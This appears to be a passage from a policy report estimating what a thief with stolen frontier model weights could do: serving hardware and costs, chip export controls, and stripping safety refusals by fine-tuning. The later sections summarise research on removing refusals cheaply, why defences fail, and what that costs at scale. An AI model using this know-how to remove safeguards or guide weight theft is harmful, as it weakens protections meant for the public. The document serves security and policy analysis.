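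More recent gains have been smaller. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports that a better way of sharing tokens among the copies raised total output by 0.84% to 7.34%, depending on the test. A thief could skip refinements like this and lose little output, but ignoring load balancing altogether would waste more than half of a large cluster.

Moving to another chip means redoing some of this work. When Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, ran DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, its engineers had to devise a different way to overlap communication with calculation. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports that the resulting system produced 5,700 output tokens per second per server. Newer chips also need new software to deliver their gains. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports that Nvidia's GB200 produced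 4.8 times as much output per chip as the H100. That result also depended on storing the experts in 4 bits. At higher precision, each chip produced 9,087 tokens per second instead of 13,386. Chips from other makers need larger changes because much of this software is written for Nvidia's.

### What it took to match DeepSeek

The clearest evidence of how much skill all this takes is an outside attempt to reproduce one developer's serving system. In early 2025 DeepSeek described how it ran its V3 and R1 models and published several of the tools. LMSYS tried to match DeepSeek's system and reported in May that it had nearly done so, using 96 H100s in 12 servers. Each server handled 52,300 input tokens or 22,300 output tokens per second.

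Some of the test conditions favored LMSYS. It measured reading and writing separately, each time assuming that the other half of the system had unlimited capacity. Its writing speed came within 6.6% of DeepSeek's published profile, but only when it simulated a DeepSeek technique that its own software did not yet fully support. Reading was 20% slower, or 6% slower assuming a perfectly even load. Users would have waited two to five seconds for the first word.

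The simple set-up, with the model split across pairs of servers, ran correctly but produced about a fifth as much text per server as the optimized one. Most of the skill therefore went into making the model cheaper to run. The simple set-up could be enough for a state agency that wants a few copies for its analysts, but not for a company that wants to sell access at a competitive price.

LMSYS had a lot of help that a thief would not have. DeepSeek had published the load balancer, the library that moves tokens between experts and the library that performs the main calculations. LMSYS also thanked engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn, the cloud company that lent the chips and several other software projects.

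But the project's tools are now free and work for other models. In July 2025, the month Moonshot released Kimi K2, the same community had it running on 128 H200s. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes the same two difficulties as before, slow communication and uneven use of experts, and largely the same solutions. This was easier because K2's design is close to DeepSeek-V3's. AI coding agents might help a thief whose stolen model has a less familiar design.

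Efficiency also depends on the number of servers. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), which calculates DeepSeek's speed from chip specifications, finds that each server produces more tokens when more servers run the model together, because each chip then holds fewer experts and has room for larger batches. DeepSeek's own service averaged 14,800 output tokens per second per server over one day in February 2025, while giving each user 20 to 22 tokens per second, according to figures reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. A thief with two servers could not match DeepSeek's cost per token, even with DeepSeek's best engineers.

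### The same weights under different hosts

Mistakes in serving a model can also make it worse, and Kimi K2 provides unusually good evidence of this. After Moonshot published the weights, many companies began selling access to the model, and users complained that it behaved differently from one company to another. The complaints were mostly about tool calls, the structured requests that an agent relies on for almost everything it does, such as running a search or opening a file with other software.

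Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares the hosts. Moonshot sent each of them the same 4,000 requests and checked how often the tool calls followed the required format. It also scored how closely each host agreed with Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool. The model's output is partly random, so even Moonshot's service scores only about 84% against itself on that second measure, and Moonshot accepts anything above 80%. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of K2, from a test that November:

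| Host | Tool calls made | Correct format | Agreement on when to call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Standard for comparison |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | 80% or more |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | 80% or more |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

All of these companies run AI models commercially. Even so, more than a quarter of Together's tool calls were malformed, and Nebius made about half as many calls as Moonshot did. Groq's calls were all correctly formatted but often came at the wrong time. For the later K2 Thinking model, the share of correctly formatted calls ranged from 83% to 100% across hosts.

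Moonshot competes with these hosts and treats its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the result. But the format check is objective, and anyone can run it because Moonshot published the code and half of the test requests. Several hosts got perfect scores, which shows that outsiders can run the model properly.

An engineer working with vLLM traced some of the causes. On the first attempt K2 made 218 usable tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes three faults in the software around the model:

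- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model carried on with the conversation as plain text.
- It converted empty messages into a form that K2's template could not handle, which put stray code into the prompt.
- It threw away valid tool calls if their labels departed slightly from the official format.

Once these were mostly fixed, the number of usable calls rose to about 1,000. More than 300 were still faulty, often because the model called tools that the user had not offered. Moonshot's own service has a component called the Enforcer that stops the model from naming such tools. The service also corrects badly formatted labels in earlier messages before the model reads them. Neither the Enforcer nor this correction is in the weights. Until Moonshot's engineers explained them, an outsider could have concluded that the model was unreliable.

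Those engineers also rewrote K2's template to solve the first two problems. A thief can't ask the developer for such help and would have to find each fault by reading raw output. If the developer sells access to the same model, the thief can send identical questions to both copies and look for differences, although the developer's filters and hidden harness will make the comparison less reliable. If the model has never been released, the thief may have only benchmark scores to compare against, either published by the developer or found alongside the weights.

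These faults matter most when the thief builds a harness. Kimi K2 Thinking can make up to 300 tool calls in answer to one prompt. If each call has a 99% chance of working, there is about a 5% chance that all 300 will work. A good harness detects failed calls and lets the model try again, so most errors need not end the task. But the thief has to write that harness to match the format the model learned in training, probably without the developer's documentation.

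Moonshot found "widespread" differences between its own service and other hosts, and attributed many strange benchmark scores to incorrect randomness settings. Its full set of tests for such problems took about 15 hours on the two H20 servers. A careful thief with the right hardware and reference scores could run the same tests in a day and at least learn whether something was wrong.

### How quickly the hardware requirement falls

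These requirements apply to one model at one point in time. Smaller models keep catching up with older, larger ones, so a given level of ability needs less hardware over time. The RAND study *Small models, big threats* (Puri, January 2026) measured how fast this is happening.

Puri averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, Puri looked at the models that had reached a given average and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average of 35%, that size shrank roughly tenfold in a year, and the trend was similar for higher averages. The web sources date from May 2025, so that year probably ended about then.

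If the same rate held for models like the reference model, one with 200 billion parameters would match it a year later and fit on two H200s. That is a stretch, because the best score on the leaderboard was only 52% and models near the frontier may not shrink as fast. Developers can also tune small models to do well on familiar tests, as Puri acknowledges. The choice of statistic may also exaggerate the trend. If hobbyists upload hundreds of variants of one good small model, the typical size falls without any further progress. Still, a good small model has to exist before anyone can copy it, so the downward trend in size isn't in doubt.

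Puri then estimated the computing power that four kinds of malicious campaign would need with models of under 30 billion parameters: fraudulent emails to a company of about 1,000 people, a network of fake social media accounts, 100,000 fake nude images and a phone scam with a cloned voice. Puri based the scale of each on real cases. The study measured how much work a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, had to do for each piece of text, image or sound. It then varied the assumptions over many simulations and raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for tasks it had left out. Ten V100s were enough for every campaign, and second-hand ones would cost thousands of dollars in total.

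This shows that such campaigns need little hardware, but not that they would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough. The stolen model would be much more capable, and the text campaigns are small enough that even the slow copy in ordinary memory could handle them. The fake accounts, for instance, would post at most 100,000 messages of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. Generating these at 5 tokens per second would take about 23 days, within the 15 to 30 days the study allowed.

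The leaderboard models got smaller because developers trained new models to do more with fewer parameters, whereas a thief is starting from a finished model. The thief can round its weights further or wait for cheaper chips, but a tenfold reduction would require training a smaller model to imitate the stolen one. By the time that was finished, an open-weight model of similar size might perform as well.

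## Running many copies when advanced chips are restricted

A thief who gets one copy running can set up more in the same way until the chips run out. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, which may also limit what China could do with a stolen model.

### From chips to agents

One copy of a model can run several agents at once, each working on its own task. The number working at the same time is roughly:

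agents = (chips assigned ÷ chips per copy) × agents per copy

Each copy of the reference model needs 16 H200s and can handle 19 conversations of 100,000 tokens at once. A thief with 16 chips could therefore run 19 agents, while one with 100,000 chips could run 6,250 copies, or about 119,000 agents. If each agent needs only 20,000 tokens, either thief could run five times as many.

This simple formula understates how many agents an owner of many chips can run. Suppose 320 H200s run the model as 20 separate copies. Most of their memory then holds duplicate weights, leaving only about 3,800 GB for conversations, enough for 380 long ones. If the 320 chips share a single copy, they have almost 42,000 GB left, enough for about 4,200 long conversations. Each chip then has to read some 6 GB of weights and 130 GB of stored conversation for every token, which takes at least 28 milliseconds, so each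 agent can write up to 35 tokens per second.

Arranged this way, 100,000 chips could run about 1.3 million agents. Communication between the chips would lower the speed, but a larger cluster would still run more agents per chip. A state with 6,250 times as many chips as a criminal group could run nearly 70,000 times as many agents.

An agent is not equivalent to an employee, because it works around the clock and writes faster than a person but needs somebody to give it useful tasks and check the results. A state with a million agents might run out of people to supervise them before it ran out of chips.

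### What Washington allows and Beijing discourages

American export controls differ from chip to chip. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with earlier limits. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory about 20% faster, and memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed for generating text. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argued that the controls were aimed at training and overlooked China's growing capacity for inference, which benefited from steady access to suitable chips and very efficient serving. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to grant them a few months later.

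The US loosened its chip export controls further in January 2026. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), officials now review exports to China of the H200 and equivalent or weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming they will refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second and a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The H200 is well under both limits, at 4,800 GB per second and a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

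Other conditions are that total shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what US customers have received, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to screen anyone who uses them remotely. Screening might stop a blacklisted organisation from renting the chips to run a stolen model, but it would do little if the buyer itself had the weights, or if the Chinese government told the buyer to cooperate.

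The US government approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation products to China in the quarter to 25 October. In November the company said it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

Beijing has been at least as much of an obstacle because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. In 2025 its regulators discouraged them from buying the H20. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allows each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which have to stay outside the mainland.

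By November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion, which would cover only 120,000 chips even at $20,000 each.

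The same story cites an earlier report that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. The officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to prefer Chinese chips for inference. Under that policy, a stolen model would run mostly on Chinese chips, although a government laboratory could presumably get an exemption.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. If each card has 60 GB of memory, one copy of the reference model would take about 40 cards, and the whole order could hold 75,000 copies. The copies would run slowly, because cards of this type usually have slower memory than an H200 and slower connections to one another. Still, if the cards arrive, they would add a great deal of legal inference capacity.

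### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Many restricted chips have reached China anyway. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement to the committee, he said that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

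Ferreira describes a trade in export-restricted Nvidia AI chips worth billions of dollars (*Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, 2026). Researchers also found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, according to Outlook India (*Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*, 2026).

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). An advanced chip needs roughly 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be about 750,000 to 1 million chips.

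Judging by prices, smugglers have not met the demand. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, and a Blackwell server cost more than 20 million, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. The two H200 servers needed to run one copy of the reference model would therefore cost more than 12 million yuan, or about $1.8 million. A state could easily afford ten copies at that price, but ten thousand would cost about $18 billion, and that many servers may not be for sale.

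Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries, which was largely legal until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, then issued a rule intended to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

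According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already providing this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned users.

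Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s, enough for 47 copies of the reference model. A data centre could rent that many chips to Chinese customers without coming under the remote-access part of the rule, and several unconnected data centres could each do the same. Whether the rule applies also depends on where the customer is headquartered and what the exporter knows. An intelligence agency could rent through a front company in another country if it accepted the risk of exposing the stolen weights.

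Commercial customers can't hide as easily. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule came out, and thought Chinese laboratories might train their models at home and run them overseas. A company selling access to a stolen model would need computing capacity on that commercial scale, and its suppliers would probably ask who it was.

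### What Huawei can make

China's main alternative is Huawei's Ascend line. Its bottleneck seems to be high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data very quickly. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024, and the shortage is particularly bad for inference.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) forecast that the Chinese memory maker CXMT could produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for roughly 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about twice as many as CXMT's memory would supply. Huawei could make up some of the difference with stockpiled foreign memory, and it announced that month that its next chips would use HBM of its own design. These are forecasts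 and plans from 2025, so actual production may have been quite different.

Huawei's chips can run a large model well when there are enough of them. The CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs closely enough to work almost as one machine. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Zuo and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese AI cloud company SiliconFlow, describe running DeepSeek-R1 on it. They used separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers, and spread the model's experts across hundreds of processors so that each held very few. The 910C can't calculate in the 8-bit number format DeepSeek used, so they converted the weights to a different one. They report about the same accuracy as DeepSeek's own service.

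Each Huawei chip processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second and generated 1,943, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per generated token. With a 15-millisecond limit, generation fell to 538 tokens per second per chip. LMSYS's optimised system processed about 6,500 prompt tokens per second and generated about 2,800 on each H100. The Huawei chip therefore roughly matched the H100 at processing prompts and reached about 70% of its output at generating text under the 50-millisecond limit. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and settings, and Huawei was advertising its own product.

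SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (2025) estimated that Huawei's machine did about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system but used almost four times as much power. A country with plenty of electricity can accept this. The machine also needs many more chips, which are harder for China to supply than electricity.

A 910C has 128 GB of memory, so 16 of them would hold the reference model with almost no memory left. Using 24, in three servers of eight, would be more practical. The chips in a CloudMatrix384 could share one copy of the weights and have memory left for about 4,500 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. Engineers who received a stolen model would still have to adapt its software to the Ascend. Huawei's engineers did this for DeepSeek, but they had full access to the model's published design.

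### How much computing power China has

Nobody outside China has a full count of its AI computing power, and estimates of its share of the world total measure different things. In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15% as of March 2025. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and Chinese owners may disclose less about their machines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of how AI might develop, put China's share at about 12% in mid-2026.

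The gap looks wider for new production. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2025 had about 5% of the total computing power of those Nvidia made, and predicted 4% for 2026. These figures understate the computing power China can use, because they leave out other Chinese chipmakers and any chips that China buys, smuggles or rents.

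For someone with stolen weights, the absolute number of chips matters too. The table shows how many separate copies of the reference model each supply of chips could run if its owners used the chips for nothing else. Some supplies overlap, so the rows can't be added up.

| Supply | Chips | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two servers | 16 H200s | 1 |
| One data centre at the limit of the remote-access rule | About 758 H200s | 47 |
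| Recent deliveries to one large internet company | About 10,000 H200s | 625 |
| Total that Beijing might approve | Under 200,000 H200s | Under 12,500 |
| A year of Huawei production at the memory-limited forecast | 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs | 10,400 to 12,500 |
| Reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 600,000 H200s | 37,500 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, from SemiAnalysis' estimate | 750,000 to 1 million | 47,000 to 62,500 |

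These numbers are large for a single project. One internet company's recent chip deliveries would let an intelligence agency run 625 copies, or nearly 12,000 agents with long conversations even without pooling.

### Whether a chip shortage makes stolen weights less useful

America's rivals could steal a strong model and arguably still get much less out of it than its developer does, because they don't have enough advanced chips. One copy of the model runs a few dozen agents. To transform its economy, a state would need a vast number of agents, and therefore a vast number of chips.

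Lennart Heim of RAND compares computing power to a workforce, since a country with more chips can run more AI agents. In his ChinaTalk conversation, he also agreed that export controls matter more as models use more computation to answer each question. He expected the line between training and deployment to blur because developers already use existing models to produce data and feedback for training new ones. A state with few chips would then have to choose between using them to run a stolen model and using them to improve it.

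The workforce comparison fits commercial services well. Suppose 100 million people each use 10,000 tokens a day from the reference model, for a daily total of one trillion. A copy running on two servers can serve 100 users at once at 20 tokens per second each, or about 173 million tokens a day. The service would therefore need about 5,800 copies, or 93,000 H200s, and more at busy times. More efficient serving could reduce this several-fold, but the company running the service would still need tens of thousands of chips that it could otherwise use for its own model.

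It fits hacking much less well. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to do original security research.

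Some of the conditions favoured the models. The institute switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. A real attack could take longer or fail. A thief would also have to overcome the model's refusals.

At the late-November rental price, $168 pays for two H200 servers for about an hour and a half. That is a little optimistic for a thief, because OpenAI spreads the cost of its chips over many users. If $168 bought 11 million tokens at $15 per million, a lone agent writing 50 tokens per second would take about two and a half days to produce them, and renting the servers for that long would cost nearly $7,000. That figure is probably too high, because agents read much more than they write, and reading is faster. Under either estimate, the thief needs to run only one copy of the model.

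Attacking many targets doesn't take many chips either. Attacking a thousand networks at $168 each would cost $168,000. At the same rental price, that would rent enough chips to run one copy for about 64 days, or ten copies for less than a week. Ten copies need 160 H200s, far fewer than even the new remote-access limit. Attackers would probably run short of people before they ran short of chips, because someone has to choose the targets and make use of a thousand break-ins.

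Original research can also take relatively little computing power. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, although experts had been examining the scheme for two years. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. By the same rough conversion, that equals about 15 copies running on 240 chips for 60 hours, and a single copy might have done the work in 38 days.

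Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, so the attack did not expose any real messages or systems. The model also worked with an expert and ran inside Anthropic's own software, and it is hard to tell from the cost of one success how many other research problems would have used up the same money without a result. But a state that found a similar weakness in a scheme already in use might be able to keep it secret and exploit it for years without running the model again.

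Many of the uses that most worry security officials need only a few copies of the model. Chip controls do far more to limit the uses that would make a rival rich, because those need many copies. Other uses fall in between. For example, a spy agency that wanted AI agents to read everything it intercepts would have to be selective if it were short of chips.

Chips made with older manufacturing processes can also run many copies of a model if engineers connect more of them and accept a larger electricity bill, as the CloudMatrix384 shows. China doesn't have enough suitable chips of any kind to meet all its demand at once, but a government can decide who goes without. Moving 10,000 H200s from an internet company to a state project would slow the company's services or research, but it wouldn't require an exporter's approval.

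Even when chip restrictions don't prevent a use of stolen weights, they can delay it until it is less valuable. A project that would take 5,000 copies ten weeks would take 1,000 copies nearly a year. By then, the developer may have released a stronger model, and defenders may have fixed the weaknesses the project was meant to exploit.

### Whether theft undermines the controls

Chip controls are meant to keep rivals from building the best models, but people who worry about theft argue that a thief can get one without building it. A country that stole a model could use its scarce chips to run it instead of training its own.

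If an H200 performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, 10,000 of them would need about 35 days for the reference model's final training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A large Chinese company could manage that if it already had the developer's data and methods. Otherwise, if failed experiments and earlier versions take ten times as much computation as the final run, they would occupy the same chips for more than another 11 months. With the stolen weights, the company could run 625 copies of the model on those chips as soon as its engineers had the software working.

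Both arguments can be right, because theft improves the model that each chip runs while controls limit the number of chips. A state with a tenth as many chips as its rival could still run only about a tenth as many agents after stealing the rival's model, but each agent would be as good as the rival's. Better agents may be all it needs to break into a network or find a flaw in a cipher, but the shortage of chips would remain the bigger problem if it wanted to run an economy on AI agents.

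Chip controls affect the incentive to steal weights in two ways. They give a rival another reason to steal, because avoiding a year of training on 10,000 chips matters more when chips are scarce. They also make the stolen weights less useful, because the rival can run fewer copies. Which effect is larger depends on what the thief wants the model for. A spy agency that needs ten copies has more reason to steal under the controls, since they hardly limit its use of the model, while a cloud company that needs ten thousand would still be short of chips after the theft.

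## Removing safeguards and adapting the model to a task

Chip controls limit how many copies of a stolen model a thief can run, but they don't affect which requests each copy refuses. A developer trains its model to refuse some requests and tunes it for its own products, and a thief may want to change both. The usual way to do this is fine-tuning. How far it is cheap and therefore open to anyone, as people often say, depends on whether the thief wants the model to stop refusing requests, do a familiar job in a particular way, or learn something it doesn't know.

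| Aim | Data | Computing | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusing | Dozens to hundreds of examples | Hours, on enough chips to hold the model | Someone who can train a model of that size |
| Fit a known task | Good examples of the task, or an automatic way to mark attempts | Hours to days, and more chips if the model learns by practising | The same, plus someone who knows the task |
| Add missing knowledge or skill | Specialist material, or realistic problems with reliable answers | Days or much longer, depending on the gap | The same, plus experts in the subject |

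Removing safeguards takes little data because refusal is mostly a behaviour added on top of the model's existing knowledge. A model learns chemistry, for example, from the huge body of text it first trains on. Safety training later teaches it to recognise and refuse certain requests, but the knowledge of chemistry stays in the weights.

### Which safeguards come with the weights

The filters that screen requests and answers stay on the developer's servers, and a thief has no reason to rebuild them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily switch off filters even when developers publish them alongside an open-weight model. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the company's own service, which had a filter, and on another host's service, which ran the official weights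 without one.

A stolen model keeps the refusals it was trained to make, but these may not cover what the thief wants to do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testing bodies, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated network. The testers also had the safeguards around American closed models switched off to measure what those models could do. A thief who takes the weights without those surrounding safeguards gets much the same result.

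A thief could also steal a copy that was never trained to refuse requests, and would then have no refusals to remove. Developers make such copies for testing. OpenAI, for instance, used a "helpful-only" version of o3 for comparison in a study of its open-weight model.

### How well refusals survive tampering

Researchers showed early on that refusals were easy to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites 2023 work in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Another team did something similar with only about a hundred examples.

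Developers have since tried to make refusals harder to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of these efforts. It tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

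Every model failed, with at least one attack raising its score above 0.74. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but smaller trials included models with 32 billion and 70 billion, which scored 0.86 and 0.93 after training on 64 examples. Size therefore gave no protection in that range.

The defences helped little. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, against 45% for the ordinary version. Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack but failed against a full-strength one. Casper and colleagues found that developers across the field often report that their defences withstand thousands of examples of hostile training, but that the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

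Removing refusals carelessly can make the model much less capable. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 90% condition and pushed only for the most harmful answers, one 8-billion-parameter model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%. The model would still have complied with every request, but its answers would have been much less useful. A thief therefore needs to test the altered copy, which is easier for a coding model than for one meant to advise on a laboratory procedure.

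Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals. A firm that fine-tuned a stolen model for its customers could lose safeguards it wanted to keep. It would then have to rebuild them, along with the missing filters.

Removing refusals seems to unlock more dangerous abilities in larger models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compared dangerous abilities before and after removal in two families of open-weight models, and found a wider gap in the larger models because the smaller ones had fewer such abilities for refusals to block.

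### The price at two trillion parameters

The reference model is almost thirty times as large as the largest model in *TamperBench*. Training it on a thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each would take 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, at 600 billion operations per token. An H200 doing 400 trillion useful operations per second would need 25 minutes for this, but the model is too large to fit in one H200's memory.

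The main difficulty is memory, because training software has to hold the weights, their gradients (which indicate how to adjust each weight to reduce error) and usually the optimiser state. Engineers can avoid most of the extra memory use by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. The chip-rental company Spheron estimates that training an adapter for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 takes about 1.5 times as much memory as running the model, while changing every weight takes about four times as much.

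Real set-ups can be much larger. *Finetune Kimi K2.5 VL in NeMo Automodel*, a recipe for Nvidia's training software, uses 256 H100s (32 servers with eight each) for a model with a trillion parameters. Doubling that for the reference model gives 512 chips. The table applies these figures to the reference model at the late-November rental prices used earlier.

| Job | Memory | Chips | Rent per day |
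|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 2,000 GB | 16 H200s | $2,600 |
| Train an adapter | 3,000 GB | 24 H200s | $4,000 |
| Change every weight, by Spheron's multiplier | 8,000 GB | 64 H200s | $10,600 |
| Fine-tune with twice the chips in Nvidia's recipe | 41,000 GB available | 512 H100s | $36,000 |

Spheron's multiplier is probably too low for changing every weight, because training usually needs more precise numbers than one byte can hold. But even the largest set-up would cost only about $250,000 for a week, including time for failed attempts. Fine-tuning a model of this size therefore costs far more than $200, but a state or a large firm could easily afford it, and a successful criminal group could afford it too.

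The skill required is harder to estimate. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The framework comes from the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models and so has some interest in this conclusion. But people who do this work also report difficulties. In a Hacker News thread started by addiefoote8, a member of the company Workshop Labs called the public tools for training big models "surprisingly pretty abysmal". The company had written much faster training code and planned to check whether releasing it would help people do dangerous biological work.

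Training software is getting better. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes free software that cut the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3 from 199.5 GB per chip to under 80 GB, the capacity of an H100. That helps a thief whose stolen model has a similar design. If the design is unfamiliar, the thief's engineers would have to write training code as well as serving code, and a mistake in training code can damage the weights without producing an error message.

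A shortage of skill matters less if thieves share their work. Tse and colleagues note that once one person has modified a model, the altered version can spread to many users. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and the people who download them need no training skills. A thief could spread a stolen model in the same way. Each new user would still need two servers to run the reference model at a useful speed, so for most people the obstacle would be the hardware rather than the model's refusals.

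### Fitting the model to a job

A thief may just want the model to write in a certain style, follow an agency's report format or work with its software, and have no interest in forbidden requests. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* recommends adapters for such changes, including teaching a model to use tools in a loop. The thief could write a harness with its own format for tool calls and train the model to follow it, instead of working out the exact format the developer used.

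Kimi K3 is the best available guide to the cost of adapting a model of the reference model's size. *Self-hosting Kimi K3 (2.8T) in 2026* puts it at 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active. Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning, trained K3 on a long and difficult coding task. Within a day, after 50 training steps, K3 matched the performance that a model of around 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. Applied Compute chose an example that advertises its service, and coding is a convenient task because a program can check whether the code works. Still, the result suggests that a large model can be quicker to adapt than a small one, which partly makes up for its cost.

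Learning by practice takes more chips than learning from examples because the model has to attempt each problem many times so that the training software can reward the attempts that succeed. If a thief gives the reference model 50 steps of practice, with 512 attempts per step and 50,000 tokens per attempt, the model has to generate 1.28 billion tokens. One copy serving 100 conversations at 20 tokens per second each would take more than a week to do this, and eight copies on 128 H200s would take about a day. At roughly $15 per million tokens, generating the attempts would cost about $19,000, not including the training itself.

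Companies can openly fine-tune K3 for customers because Moonshot published the weights. Sending stolen weights to these companies would risk exposure, so a thief would probably have to fine-tune the model in-house. The cost is modest, but the thief needs people who can build a training environment and notice when the model passes its tests without doing the task.

### What OpenAI could add to gpt-oss

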